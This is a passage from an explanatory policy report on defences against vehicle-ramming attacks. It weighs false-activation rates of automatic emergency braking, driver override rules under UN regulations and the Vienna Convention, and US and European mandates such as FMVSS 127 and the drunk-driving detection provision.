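We can't convert these reports directly into an error rate. Many drivers never report a false activation, some reports are probably mistaken, and nobody counts the ambiguous situations in which the car correctly did nothing. The reports also cover cars that attracted attention because they seemed worse than average. Still, Hyundai's 376 reports came in over about 18 months. At the same rate per vehicle, 300 million vehicles would generate roughly 180,000 reports a year, 600 times the number of wrongful stops in the illustration.

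An attack detector could be much more selective than AEB. The Amok Safety Lock would ignore most of these cases because it acts only when the vehicle has left the road and the driver has neither braked nor steered away. But the detector would rely on the same kinds of sensors, and other parts of the technology have error rates far above one in a million. Geofencing showed the wrong limit several times in Enköping with only about 100 vehicles, and the worst car in Thatcham's ISA tests missed about a quarter of the changes in speed limit. The Chinese system that estimates a driver's intention interfered with normal driving 6.8% of the time. If it interfered at the same rate in the illustration's ambiguous situations, it would do so about 20 million times a year.

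Engineers also need a reliable way to recognise a false activation. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) treats this as essential for validating AEB. Recognising one is difficult because when a car brakes and no collision follows, there may have been no danger, or the car may have braked just in time. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) presents a way to look for false braking by city buses in recorded data by checking the time to collision.

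Checking whether a car is on course to hit someone would not be enough to detect an attack, because the driver may not intend to hurt anybody. Stopping such a driver is an error if the system is meant to identify attackers, but not if it is meant to prevent collisions.

### Tests for false activation

Regulators do test whether AEB brakes when it should not, but on a much smaller scale. The American standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to most new vehicles from September 2029. In its false-activation tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to the driver's own braking, so a car can brake noticeably for no reason and still pass. That limit is half the minimum deceleration that the UN's car standard requires in a real emergency.

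The Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal for the standard included two test scenarios. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over holes. The plate is 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, but it can reflect radar like an obstacle. In the other, the car drives between two stationary vehicles. Neither scenario includes a pedestrian, so the tests don't show how a system would respond to a parade or a crowd leaving a stadium.

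Japan proposed false-positive tests for cars in June 2018, while the United Nations was still drafting Regulation 152. The regulation has an appendix for assessing how well systems avoid false reactions, and an expert group proposed improving that appendix in July 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020).

India's Automotive Industry Standards Committee writes in a draft standard based on the UN regulation that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. This threshold is sensible for a safety aid, but it depends on how many errors drivers will tolerate. It allows many more errors than one in a million, and it would make little sense for a system that nobody could switch off.

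Track tests are also a poor way to find rare errors. Patrick Seiniger of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute notes in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches* that traditional type-approval rules use a few precisely defined cases, usually on an ideal track. Such tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appeared in one situation in 100 million. Even with cars already on the road, Hyundai began investigating the premature braking in January 2025 and did not reproduce it until June.

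Stricter requirements may make false activations more common. *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) reports that carmakers objected to the American standard on these grounds. Their argument is plausible, although they would benefit from a standard that is easier to meet. To avoid a collision at a higher speed, a car has to brake earlier, when it is harder to predict whether the driver will steer away. Waiting longer to brake prevents some false activations but results in more people being hit.

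In September 2025, France presented a paper on false activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) to the UN working party on automated vehicles. The paper cited a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports that drivers had sent to the French market surveillance authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The representative of OICA, the international carmakers' organisation, replied that a driver can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. He added that the car in Paris had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city, and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of the crash.

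The German paper at the same session was mostly about getting cars to brake in more situations. It proposed work on better detection of pedestrians at night and on AEB for blind spots and pedal errors, according to UNECE. The working party arranged a workshop on reliability for January 2026, which France summarised in *GRVA Meeting on Information Sharing to Improve AEBS Reliability* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Later that month, the working party approved a proposal from Germany and Japan for a group to revise Regulation 152 (GlobalAutoRegs, *AEBS*, 2026).

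### What a wrongful stop costs

The cost of a wrongful stop varies enormously with where it happens and how long it lasts.

On a motorway, the main danger is the vehicle behind. At 120 km/h, a car following one second behind has a gap of about 33 metres. If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, he hits it about five seconds after it began to brake, going 27 km/h faster than it. Tesla owners who complained about phantom braking often feared this kind of crash, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*. NHTSA found no collisions in that case, partly because the cars slowed only briefly and did not stop. Hyundai's case, in which the emergency system did the braking, included four reports of rear-end crashes. A system meant to protect crowds could avoid most of this risk by switching itself off on motorways, where crowds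 are rare.

Even a gentle stop could be dangerous at a **level crossing**. If the system wrongly identified someone walking over the tracks as a victim, it might stop the vehicle in the path of a train. A driver who could cancel the intervention would lose a few seconds. A mistaken 60-minute immobilisation, which the petition before the Bundestag committee would have imposed after a vehicle hit people, could be fatal. The designers could use a map to exclude level crossings, but an error in the map might then cost the driver his life.

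A **driver fleeing an assault** is the hardest case, because he may really be driving at people. He accelerates towards a crowd without braking, so a more accurate sensor would make the system more likely to stop him wrongly. The stop would also leave him with the people he was trying to escape, and warning bystanders wouldn't help if they were the attackers.

An **ambulance** meets many more ambiguous situations than an ordinary car, because its crew may have to approach groups of people several times in a shift. The crew expects people to move, and may have to drive on the pavement to get through. Each stop delays the patient's care. The Amok Safety Lock's minimum speed of 10 km/h would let the ambulance creep through a crowd, but the system could still stop it on a clearer stretch. An exemption would be simple to write. The American AEB standard already lets manufacturers provide an off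 switch, but only in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies, so it would not cover an ambulance service.

### Why the override matters so much

In each of these settings, a driver who can cancel the intervention avoids most of the harm. Tesla owners typically pressed the accelerator when their cars slowed for no reason, and the cars carried on in their lanes. Seiniger (2021) explains that drivers can always overrule AEB because the system may wrongly predict a crash, and a false intervention could endanger other traffic.

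Because drivers can override these systems, manufacturers can sell them with error rates that would be unacceptable otherwise. A driver can see that the obstacle is a shadow, or that the pedestrian has already stepped back, and correct the mistake within a second or two. This works well for ordinary driving because the computer and the driver tend to make different mistakes.

But the arrangement assumes that the driver wants to avoid hitting people, and an attacker does not. Making the override harder to use would stop some attackers who act on impulse, but it would also delay drivers correcting a real mistake. Removing it would leave the computer's accuracy as the only safeguard, so the system would again need an error rate of something like one in 100 million.

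False activations also weaken systems that leave drivers more freedom. In 2018 the Nordic countries told a UN working party that false AEB warnings were already causing problems with user acceptance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If drivers respond by turning AEB off, more people will die in ordinary accidents too. An unpopular anti-terrorist function could do a lot of harm if it made people distrust the braking system it shared.

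### Are slow stops near pedestrians cheap?

A defender of non-overridable braking could reply that the system doesn't need to work on motorways, only near pedestrians, where traffic is usually slow and a needless stop would delay the driver by a few seconds. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in just over a second and about three metres. Such a stop would rarely hurt anyone in the car or behind it, although standing passengers on a bus might fall.

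The reply is fairly convincing for brief stops. Suppose each of the 300 million vehicles meets 500 ambiguous situations a year at low speed, since these are common in car parks and at school gates and zebra crossings. An error rate of one in a million would cause 150,000 wrongful stops a year. If each stop lasted ten seconds, drivers across the country would lose about 400 hours a year in total, a trivial loss if the system prevented even one death.

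Some stops could be much more serious than the average. If only one in a thousand trapped a threatened driver or left a car on a railway line, there would be 150 such incidents a year, compared with about six attacks. If every stop immobilised the vehicle for an hour, the total delay would rise from 400 hours to 150,000, not counting delays to the traffic behind. Carmakers already worry about systems that intervene too readily in towns. When Germany proposed an urban emergency braking system, OICA's representative warned that it could be intrusive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

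Restricting the system to low speeds also removes much of its benefit. The attackers in Berlin and Magdeburg reached almost 50 km/h, so a system that worked only up to 30 km/h would have missed the fastest and most dangerous parts of those attacks. Extending it to 50 km/h would cover them, but at that speed a vehicle that brakes by mistake is more likely to be hit from behind.

A short lock might be a reasonable compromise. The vehicle would brake to a stop whatever the driver did, then let him move again after two seconds unless someone was still directly in front. An innocent driver would lose very little time, and an attacker would keep losing the speed that makes a vehicle deadly. But the lock would trap a driver surrounded by a hostile crowd for as long as people stayed in front of him.

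## Why does the law let drivers override these systems?

Current European rules let the driver override emergency braking at any time, so a system that locked the driver out for even two seconds would break them. The main obstacles to such a lock are now the technical regulations for vehicles and doubts about their sensors. The usual explanation is the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, but that treaty has left room for such a lock since 2016.

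### The Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, sets common traffic rules for its member countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle". The driver must also be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction under Article 13.

The treaty's drafters wrote Article 8 as a duty on drivers to control their vehicles so that they don't hurt anyone. Other articles require drivers to avoid endangering people and to take extra care around pedestrians. An attacker uses the control that Article 8 gives him to violate these duties.

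When cars began to brake and steer for themselves, governments had to decide whether such systems were compatible with Article 8. An early proposal would have treated any vehicle approved under the UN's technical regulations as complying with the treaty. Germany and France objected that this would conflict with the driver's duty of control, according to UNECE (2010), the UN commission that oversees these rules. Four years later, both countries joined Belgium, Italy and Austria in proposing a similar amendment, which took effect in March 2016.

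The amendment accepts a system that influences how a vehicle is driven if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It conforms to the UN's technical regulations.
2. The driver can override it or switch it off.

The German government's explanation in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Artikel 8 und 39 des Übereinkommens* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2016) also presents these as alternatives. A brake that nobody could override would therefore satisfy the treaty if a UN regulation provided for it. At present, UN Regulation 152 requires that drivers be able to override automatic emergency braking, and it does so because of the treaty. Governments could allow non-overridable braking by changing the regulation, without amending the treaty.

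A further amendment, which the parties accepted in January 2022, allows automated driving. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), a vehicle meets the requirement to have a driver while it is using an automated driving system that complies with national law and any applicable international rules. This applies only within the country whose law allows it. The system must also control the vehicle "on a sustained basis", so a brake that takes over from a human for two seconds would not qualify.

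### Which countries are bound

The United Nations lists 91 parties to the convention, including Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Spain, Mexico and South Korea signed it but never ratified it, and the United States and Japan did neither. Norway is a party, but a reservation exempts it from the duty of control in Article 8.

The Vienna Convention requires governments to bring their traffic rules into line with it. The technical regulations, which come from a separate 1958 agreement, affect carmakers more directly. Countries can choose which of these regulations to apply, as *Völker- und europarechtliche Vorgaben für das automatisierte Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020) explains. The European Union joined the agreement in 1997, and its type-approval law refers to the regulations. Cars in Spain therefore have the same override as cars in Germany,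 although Spain never ratified the convention.

### The Bundestag's refusal

On 27 November 2025, eleven months after the Magdeburg attack, the German parliament rejected a petition for a device against vehicle attacks. The petitioner cited attacks on crowds, such as those at Christmas markets, and wanted all new cars to have an extended version of the immobiliser, which stops thieves from starting the engine. The device would stop a car that hit a person and immobilise it for 60 minutes, which would also catch hit-and-run drivers. The petitioner thought the crash sensors already fitted to many cars could be used for this.

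In its reply to the petition, which only 53 people co-signed, Deutscher Bundestag (2025) gives the clearest official refusal of such a mandate, drawing on the federal government's views. It argues that drivers must keep full control of their vehicles and that current systems cannot reliably distinguish a person from an object. It adds that any mandate would have to come from the European Union, because EU law governs type approval.

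The argument about control is correct for the systems now on sale. The petitions committee traces the override to the Vienna Convention and says drivers need it to prevent emergency braking for no reason or a stop on a level crossing. Under the convention, a driver who has to stop on the tracks must try to move the vehicle off them, and a 60-minute lock would make that impossible.

The argument is weaker, however, as a reason for doing nothing. Since 2016 the treaty has accepted systems that conform to UN regulations, whether or not the driver can override them, but the committee does not mention this. Germany helped propose the amendment that allowed this, and it takes part in writing the regulations. Germany could not have imposed the petitioner's device on its own, but it could have asked for a narrow exception to the override.

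The argument about sensors is stronger, especially against the petitioner's plan to use existing equipment. The committee points out that event data recorders often rely on a signal from the airbags to detect a crash, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian. A car that relied on the same signal might not detect that it had hit anyone, even if it was driven through a crowd.

But the committee also asks for certainty, which is too strict a standard because every AEB system acts on an uncertain prediction. If a car mistakes a rubbish bin for a person and stops after hitting it, little harm is done, because a driver who has just hit a bin at 40 km/h should probably stop anyway. The same mistake matters far more if the system then locks the car in place for an hour. The committee rejected the stop and the lock together, and gave no error rates for judging either one separately.

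Better sensors would weaken the case for an override, but a driver fleeing from attackers would still need one.

### IAV's proposal for limited authority

The engineers who built the Amok Safety Lock at IAV had already proposed a way to change the law. Graciano and colleagues argue that the override lets drivers carry out their legal duties but does nothing about a driver who sets out to violate them. They would allow a machine full authority over the driver only within three limits:

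- **Vehicle states.** All the necessary sensors must be working. The rules could add other conditions, such as that the vehicle is not towing a trailer.
- **Actions.** At first, the machine could only slow the vehicle down. Steering might follow later.
- **Circumstances.** The situation must be highly critical and involve a danger to human life close to the vehicle.

This is a much better starting point than the petition. A UN regulation could contain all three limits, which would bring the system within the 2016 amendment. Restricting the system to braking also rules out the worst mistakes, such as swerving into someone on the pavement.

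The limit on circumstances is the hardest to apply. A regulator can check whether a sensor is working, but a working sensor may still misread a scene. The vehicle also has to determine whether someone's life is in danger, and a legal definition of an emergency doesn't make that easier. Graciano and colleagues accept that the present certification process is inadequate for a function like this and would need updating.

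Their list also includes no time limit. A rule that returned control to the driver soon after the vehicle stopped would address most of the committee's concern about level crossings.

### Should the law make an attack impossible?

Running people down is already a serious crime. A compulsory brake against attacks, fitted to every new car, would be what the legal scholar Michael Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, calls an "impossibility structure", a government measure that aims to make a crime practically impossible for everyone instead of persuading people not to commit it. An ignition lock in every new car would also qualify, but one that a court orders for a convicted drunk driver doesn't, because the court has already found that this person broke the law. Washington's speed limiters for convicted drivers are therefore ordinary crime control by Rich's definition.

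Vehicle attacks are in some ways an ideal case for this approach. Criminal law generally relies on offenders weighing the consequences, but many people who ram crowds are prepared to die. An automatic brake works whether or not the driver fears prison. It also applies to every driver, so the police don't have to decide whom to suspect.

The objection that people should be free to break the law is also fairly weak. Rich notes that courts recognise no right to commit crimes. People most resist strict enforcement for offences such as speeding, where they feel they deserve a "sporting chance" of getting away with it, but hardly anyone would claim such a chance for an attack on a Christmas market.

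The measure would also block lawful driving, which is a serious problem. A machine can enforce a speed limit exactly because the limit is a number, but murder depends on the driver's intention, which Rich argues no device can measure perfectly. A device meant to prevent murder must therefore stop some innocent people, miss some guilty ones, or both. Rich would judge it by how often it blocks lawful conduct and how valuable that conduct is. By that test, briefly stopping a driver in a car park matters far less than trapping one who is under attack.

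Breaking the law is occasionally the right thing to do, as in Rich's example of someone who speeds to get an injured person to hospital. A prosecutor can decide not to bring charges, or a court can accept that the driver had no better choice, but those decisions come too late to help if a machine has already stopped the car. The designers could add an exception for emergencies, but Rich warns that any exception can be abused, and this one might also let an attacker through.

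The best argument for punishing a wrong instead of preventing it is that a court has time to find out what happened. In a vehicle attack, though, the court can begin only after people are dead, so the argument is much stronger against a long immobilisation than against a brief stop. Rich also worries that automated decisions deprive people of a hearing, and suggests two safeguards that a driver locked out of his car for an hour would have good reason to want: a record of each decision and a real chance for those affected to challenge it.

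Some of Rich's other concerns carry less weight here:

- **Displacement.** An attacker who can't use one method may choose another, or commit a different crime. Social scientists disagree about how often this happens. A mandate for new cars would also leave older ones unchanged for many years.
- **Moral education.** Punishment teaches the public that an act is wrong, and a crime that never happens can't be punished. But people don't need more murder trials to learn that murder is wrong.
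- **Privacy.** A device that looks for crimes collects information about people who have merely come close to committing one. A record that a driver appeared to be planning an attack could ruin his reputation, even if he had only pressed the wrong pedal.

Rich also considers who should pay for such a device. Ideally, the people who wanted to commit the crime would pay, but he argues that their failed attempts would not identify them, because some people may become less careful once they know that a device will stop them from committing a crime. A driver who heads towards a crowd might be an attacker, or he might expect the car to brake for him. Rich therefore prefers to spread the cost across society.

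In an opinion article described in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich opposes perfect prevention for most crimes because he considers the threat to freedom of thought too great. He accepts it for strict-liability crimes, which require no proof of intent.

Deliberate ramming requires proof of intent, so it seems to fall on the forbidden side of Rich's line. But his reason applies mainly to systems that try to judge what the driver is thinking. It clearly applies to the Chinese design that scores a driver's gaze and facial expression. A brake that responds to a person in the vehicle's path doesn't need to judge what the driver is thinking, because it works the same way whatever the driver wants. Rich's objection is therefore a reason to design systems that detect danger rather than motive, which is also easier to do.

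### When nobody is driving

There is no conflict over the override in a driverless vehicle, because the passenger chooses the destination but has no accelerator to press when the vehicle brakes for a crowd.

A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also have an organisation capable of managing safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The evidence must include simulations, track tests and real-road driving, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles after their release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal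 for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Governments can still object to one part of the package, a draft regulation for approving these vehicles, until six months after its notification, according to United Nations (2026).

International law is close to accepting vehicles that do all the driving, but European rules still forbid a system that brakes for two seconds against the driver's wishes. There is some logic to this difference. An automated system controls the vehicle the whole time it is driving, so its manufacturer can be asked to prove that it drives safely. With driver assistance systems, however, "the responsibility remains with the driver" (UNECE, 2024). A driver who could not override the brakes would be responsible for a vehicle they did not fully control.

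Still, the new rules weaken the claim that a human must always be able to override the machine, because they give regulators a method for deciding when a machine is safe enough without that override. A manufacturer of an anti-ramming brake could submit the same kind of safety case, but attacks are so rare that the evidence would be hard to collect.

Incidents in California show what can go wrong when a car has no human driver to correct it. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Walford (2026) reports in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public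 safety" and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

In May, seven Waymo cars had already driven between the cones into closed freeway lanes. The company told regulators that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused its freeway service that month, recalled 3,871 driving systems in June and resumed the service in late July with updated software. According to Walford, the regulator concluded from the November incidents that the changes had not solved the problem.

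Nobody in these cars wanted to enter a closed road. The case is relevant to crowds because a vehicle approaching a street closed for a festival must similarly detect that a road it normally uses is temporarily off limits. Removing the human driver eliminates the risk of a malicious driver, but the vehicle can still enter areas it shouldn't.

It also makes the vehicles much easier to control from outside. California kept a whole fleet off its freeways with one order to one company, which amounts to a compulsory geofence. Sweden could not impose anything comparable on its hauliers.

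The benefit against vehicle attacks will remain small as long as most vehicles have a steering wheel and pedals. The treaty's exception for automated driving applies only while the system is driving. A human who takes over regains the duty of control and, under the present regulations, the power to override the brakes.

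## What have governments required so far?

Governments already require much of the equipment that a defence against ramming would build on, but they justify it as a way to prevent accidents, and it generally leaves the driver in control. No government appears to have required carmakers to fit anything specifically to stop attacks.

| Where | Requirement | Vehicles | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
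| EU | AEB | Most trucks, and coaches | In force for all new vehicles since November 2018 |
| EU | ISA | Cars, vans, trucks and buses | In force for all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| EU | AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists | Cars and vans | In force for all new vehicles since July 2026 |
| United States | AEB, including for pedestrians | Cars and light trucks | Due September 2029; regulator proposes 2031 |
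| United States | AEB | Heavy trucks | Proposed in 2023, not adopted |
| United States | Detection of impaired drivers | Passenger vehicles | Ordered by Congress in 2021; no rule yet |
| Some US states and Washington, D.C. | Speed limiters | Cars of drivers with serious speeding records | Laws passed, with varying start dates |
| California | Speed warnings | New cars, trucks and buses | Vetoed in 2024 |
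| Japan | Pedal-error control | New models of automatic cars | From September 2028 |

### Europe, Britain and Japan

The EU first required AEB on heavy vehicles. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) brought in the requirement in two stages, starting with large trucks and coaches that had compressed-air brakes and air suspension. The second stage added lighter trucks and other types of brakes.

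The Commission left out vehicles for which it expected the costs to exceed the benefits, including buses with room for standing passengers. It also exempted vehicles with more than three axles because it thought manufacturers could not mount sensors on them that would work reliably. A rule meant to prevent ramming would probably have covered four-axle tippers, which are among the heaviest vehicles on city streets when loaded. The test target is a passenger car rather than a pedestrian, and the driver must be able to interrupt the braking.

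Cars followed under the General Safety Regulation of 2019, which made ISA compulsory in new models from July 2022 and in all new vehicles two years later. AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory in new models of cars and vans in July 2024, and in all new cars and vans in July 2026. Trucks and buses must detect people close to the front or the kerb side, but manufacturers may fit a warning instead of automatic braking. Many cars without pedestrian detection will remain on European roads for years because the requirement for all new cars is so recent.

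Great Britain kept the truck rule in its own law after leaving the EU, but did not copy the ISA requirement. In January 2026 the British government proposed to consult on making AEB and other safety technologies compulsory. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules for new vehicles.

Japan's requirement for pedal-error control, including its later extension to pedestrians, is likewise meant to prevent accidents.

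### The American dispute over car brakes

Nearly all new American cars have automatic emergency braking, although no federal standard for it has taken effect and how well it must work is disputed. Twenty manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it. They have now completed the last stage of that commitment, which covers heavier pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

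In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set a minimum standard for automatic braking. NHTSA issued it in 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

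The carmakers object mainly to the ban on contact. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), John Bozzella, president of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls the standard "practically impossible with available technology" and points out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests met the stopping distances. He also predicts higher prices and frustrated drivers. The association would prefer the European approach, which allows the system to reduce the severity of a collision instead of preventing it. Adopting it would be a large concession, given the impact speeds the UN standard permits.

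NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests in November 2024, though it clarified the rules on warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test. The association sued in January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The court paused the case the following month at the new government's request, and in March 2026 the government told the court it was preparing to amend the rule, according to Harris and colleagues.

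The proposed amendment appeared on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment for 60 days. It would move the deadline to September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, despite its title, and the 2029 deadline stands until the regulator adopts the change.

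The regulator's main reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This supports part of the industry's complaint, although the tests can't show whether carmakers were unable to do better or had little reason to try while the rule was in doubt. The weak performance in low light also suggests that AEB would be less effective against an attack after dark.

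Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and police organisations, considers the delay unnecessary. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that about 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The comparison is a little unfair, because a driverless car can carry far more expensive sensors than an ordinary car.

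The proposal could also produce useful evidence, because NHTSA has asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Carmakers have cited these dangers for years, and the data would show how serious they are.

### Heavy trucks

The United States does not require AEB in heavy trucks, the deadliest vehicles in the terrorist attacks. NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed requiring it in vehicles above 10,000 pounds in *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023).

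The case for the rule rested on preventing rear-end collisions. Heavy vehicles hit others from behind about 60,000 times a year in the United States, and NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 19,118 crashes and save 155 lives a year, according to Transport Topics' *Feds Move to Require AEBs for Heavy Trucks*. The American Trucking Associations, the main industry group, welcomed the proposal.

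Three years later, the agencies had taken no further action, Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions* reported in July 2026. They planned to publish a revised proposal by the end of that month. Agencies do this when they have changed a proposal substantially or when a lot of time has passed, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*. The agencies would then still have to consider comments and write a final rule.

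### Cars that refuse drunk drivers

Of these laws, a drunk-driving provision that Congress passed in 2021 comes closest to harm refusal. Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan had pushed for it after a drunk driver killed the Abbas family in 2019, according to Burke's *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech*.

The provision calls for a standard requiring new passenger vehicles to detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". Detection must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. A vehicle may monitor how someone drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. A warning alone would not be enough. But "limit" could mean anything from a low speed cap to something close to immobilisation, so how tightly a vehicle must restrict an impaired driver depends on a rule that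 nobody has written yet.

Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for that rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains the delay. NHTSA had found no product on the market that detected drunkenness both accurately and passively. It also needs a repeatable test for such products, and has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

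The hardest problem is the number of journeys. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. The report warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually, counting both sober drivers it stops and drunk ones it misses. A simple multiplication gives a much higher figure:

227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million mistakes a year

That is more than 600,000 a day. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If each episode were one trip and the system caught them all, about 64% of its interventions (227 million of 354 million) would still be against sober drivers. Drunk driving is millions of times more common than vehicle attacks, so nearly all the interventions of an equally accurate attack detector would be false alarms.

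What the car should do is also unsettled. Preventing a parked car from moving off is fairly safe, but stopping one in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

*HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), a fact sheet from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), is much more optimistic. It describes impairment-detection technology as already existing and cites an IIHS estimate that it would save more than 10,000 lives a year. Adding impairment detection to cameras that already monitor the driver could cost less than $10 per vehicle, and a breath sensor could cost $150 to $200 at first. One supplier expects its system to be in two Japanese models in 2028. These are signs of progress, but a system that is ready to sell may not be accurate enough for a regulator to impose on every driver. NHTSA knew of no technology that was even claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

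### The "kill switch" dispute

The provision concerns equipment that acts inside the car and gives the government no power to disable vehicles remotely. Opponents call it a "kill switch" mandate, and the libertarian Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) claims that it does grant this power. Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) rejects the idea that officials will soon be switching cars off remotely.

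Other objections are more serious. Opponents in Congress have raised privacy and due process, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. A police officer who suspects a driver of being drunk needs evidence and may have to defend it in court, but a sober driver whose car won't start has nobody to argue with. In *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), the motoring columnist Lauren Fix emphasises the risk of stranding sober people. Representative Scott Perry, who wants to repeal the mandate through a No Kill Switches in Cars Act, also objects to the cost, according to McGreevy's *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (2026).

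MADD replies that the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or share drivers' data, and that it would reject any system that gave the police access. This is reassuring about the campaigners' intentions, but a law that does not authorise these practices does not necessarily forbid them, and NHTSA lists privacy among the issues it must still resolve before it can propose a rule. Keeping data private would also not help the stranded driver.

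The House of Representatives has twice rejected attempts by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to cut off funding for the mandate. His November 2023 amendment failed by 201 votes to 229, with 19 Republicans voting against it, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023). The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records that his second attempt, in January 2026, failed by 164 to 268. That time 57 Republicans voted against him, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. Support for the mandate in the House therefore grew while the regulator was failing to carry it out.

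### Speed limiters for convicted drivers

States have been more willing to limit drivers who have already broken the law. Virginia and Washington state passed laws in 2025 on speed limiters for dangerous speeders, following the District of Columbia. Virginia's law allows judges to order the devices from July 2026, and Washington state's takes effect in 2029. Many states also require convicted drunk drivers to use an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA supports interlock laws and considers the devices proven for that group.

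In 2024, California's legislature passed a far milder measure for drivers in general. The bill would have required new vehicles, by 2030, to warn drivers who exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph (16 km/h), though drivers could have ignored the warning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that vehicle safety standards were a federal matter and that a separate Californian rule would create a patchwork of regulations.

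### Laws that name vehicle attacks

Legislators trying to prevent ramming attacks have asked for studies and barriers. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025, the Department of Homeland Security Vehicular Terrorism Prevention and Mitigation Act, would direct the department to study the threat and report to Congress, including on newer vehicle technology. The report might be the first official American assessment of whether technology in cars could help prevent attacks, but it would not require manufacturers to install anything.

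The European Commission's 2017 action plan for protecting public spaces offered cities funding and guidance, and sought cooperation with businesses such as car-rental companies. Sweden came closer to controlling the vehicle itself, but its towns had no clear power to require geofencing. Germany's Bundestag rejected the petition to make a device compulsory.

### Does the driver's override decide which rules pass?

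These cases suggest that mandates succeed if they prevent enough accidents and the driver can override the system, and stall if the driver can't. The European rules on AEB and ISA fit this pattern well, as does Japan's rule on pedal errors.

Objections to taking control from drivers don't explain the American cases well. The proposal to require AEB on trucks has been stuck since 2023 even though the industry supports the technology, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required only a warning. The carmakers' case against FMVSS 127 concerns performance and cost rather than control of the brakes. Congress passed the drunk-driving mandate knowing that it could keep people from using their own cars, and the House has defended it twice. That mandate has been delayed mostly because the sensors are not accurate enough.

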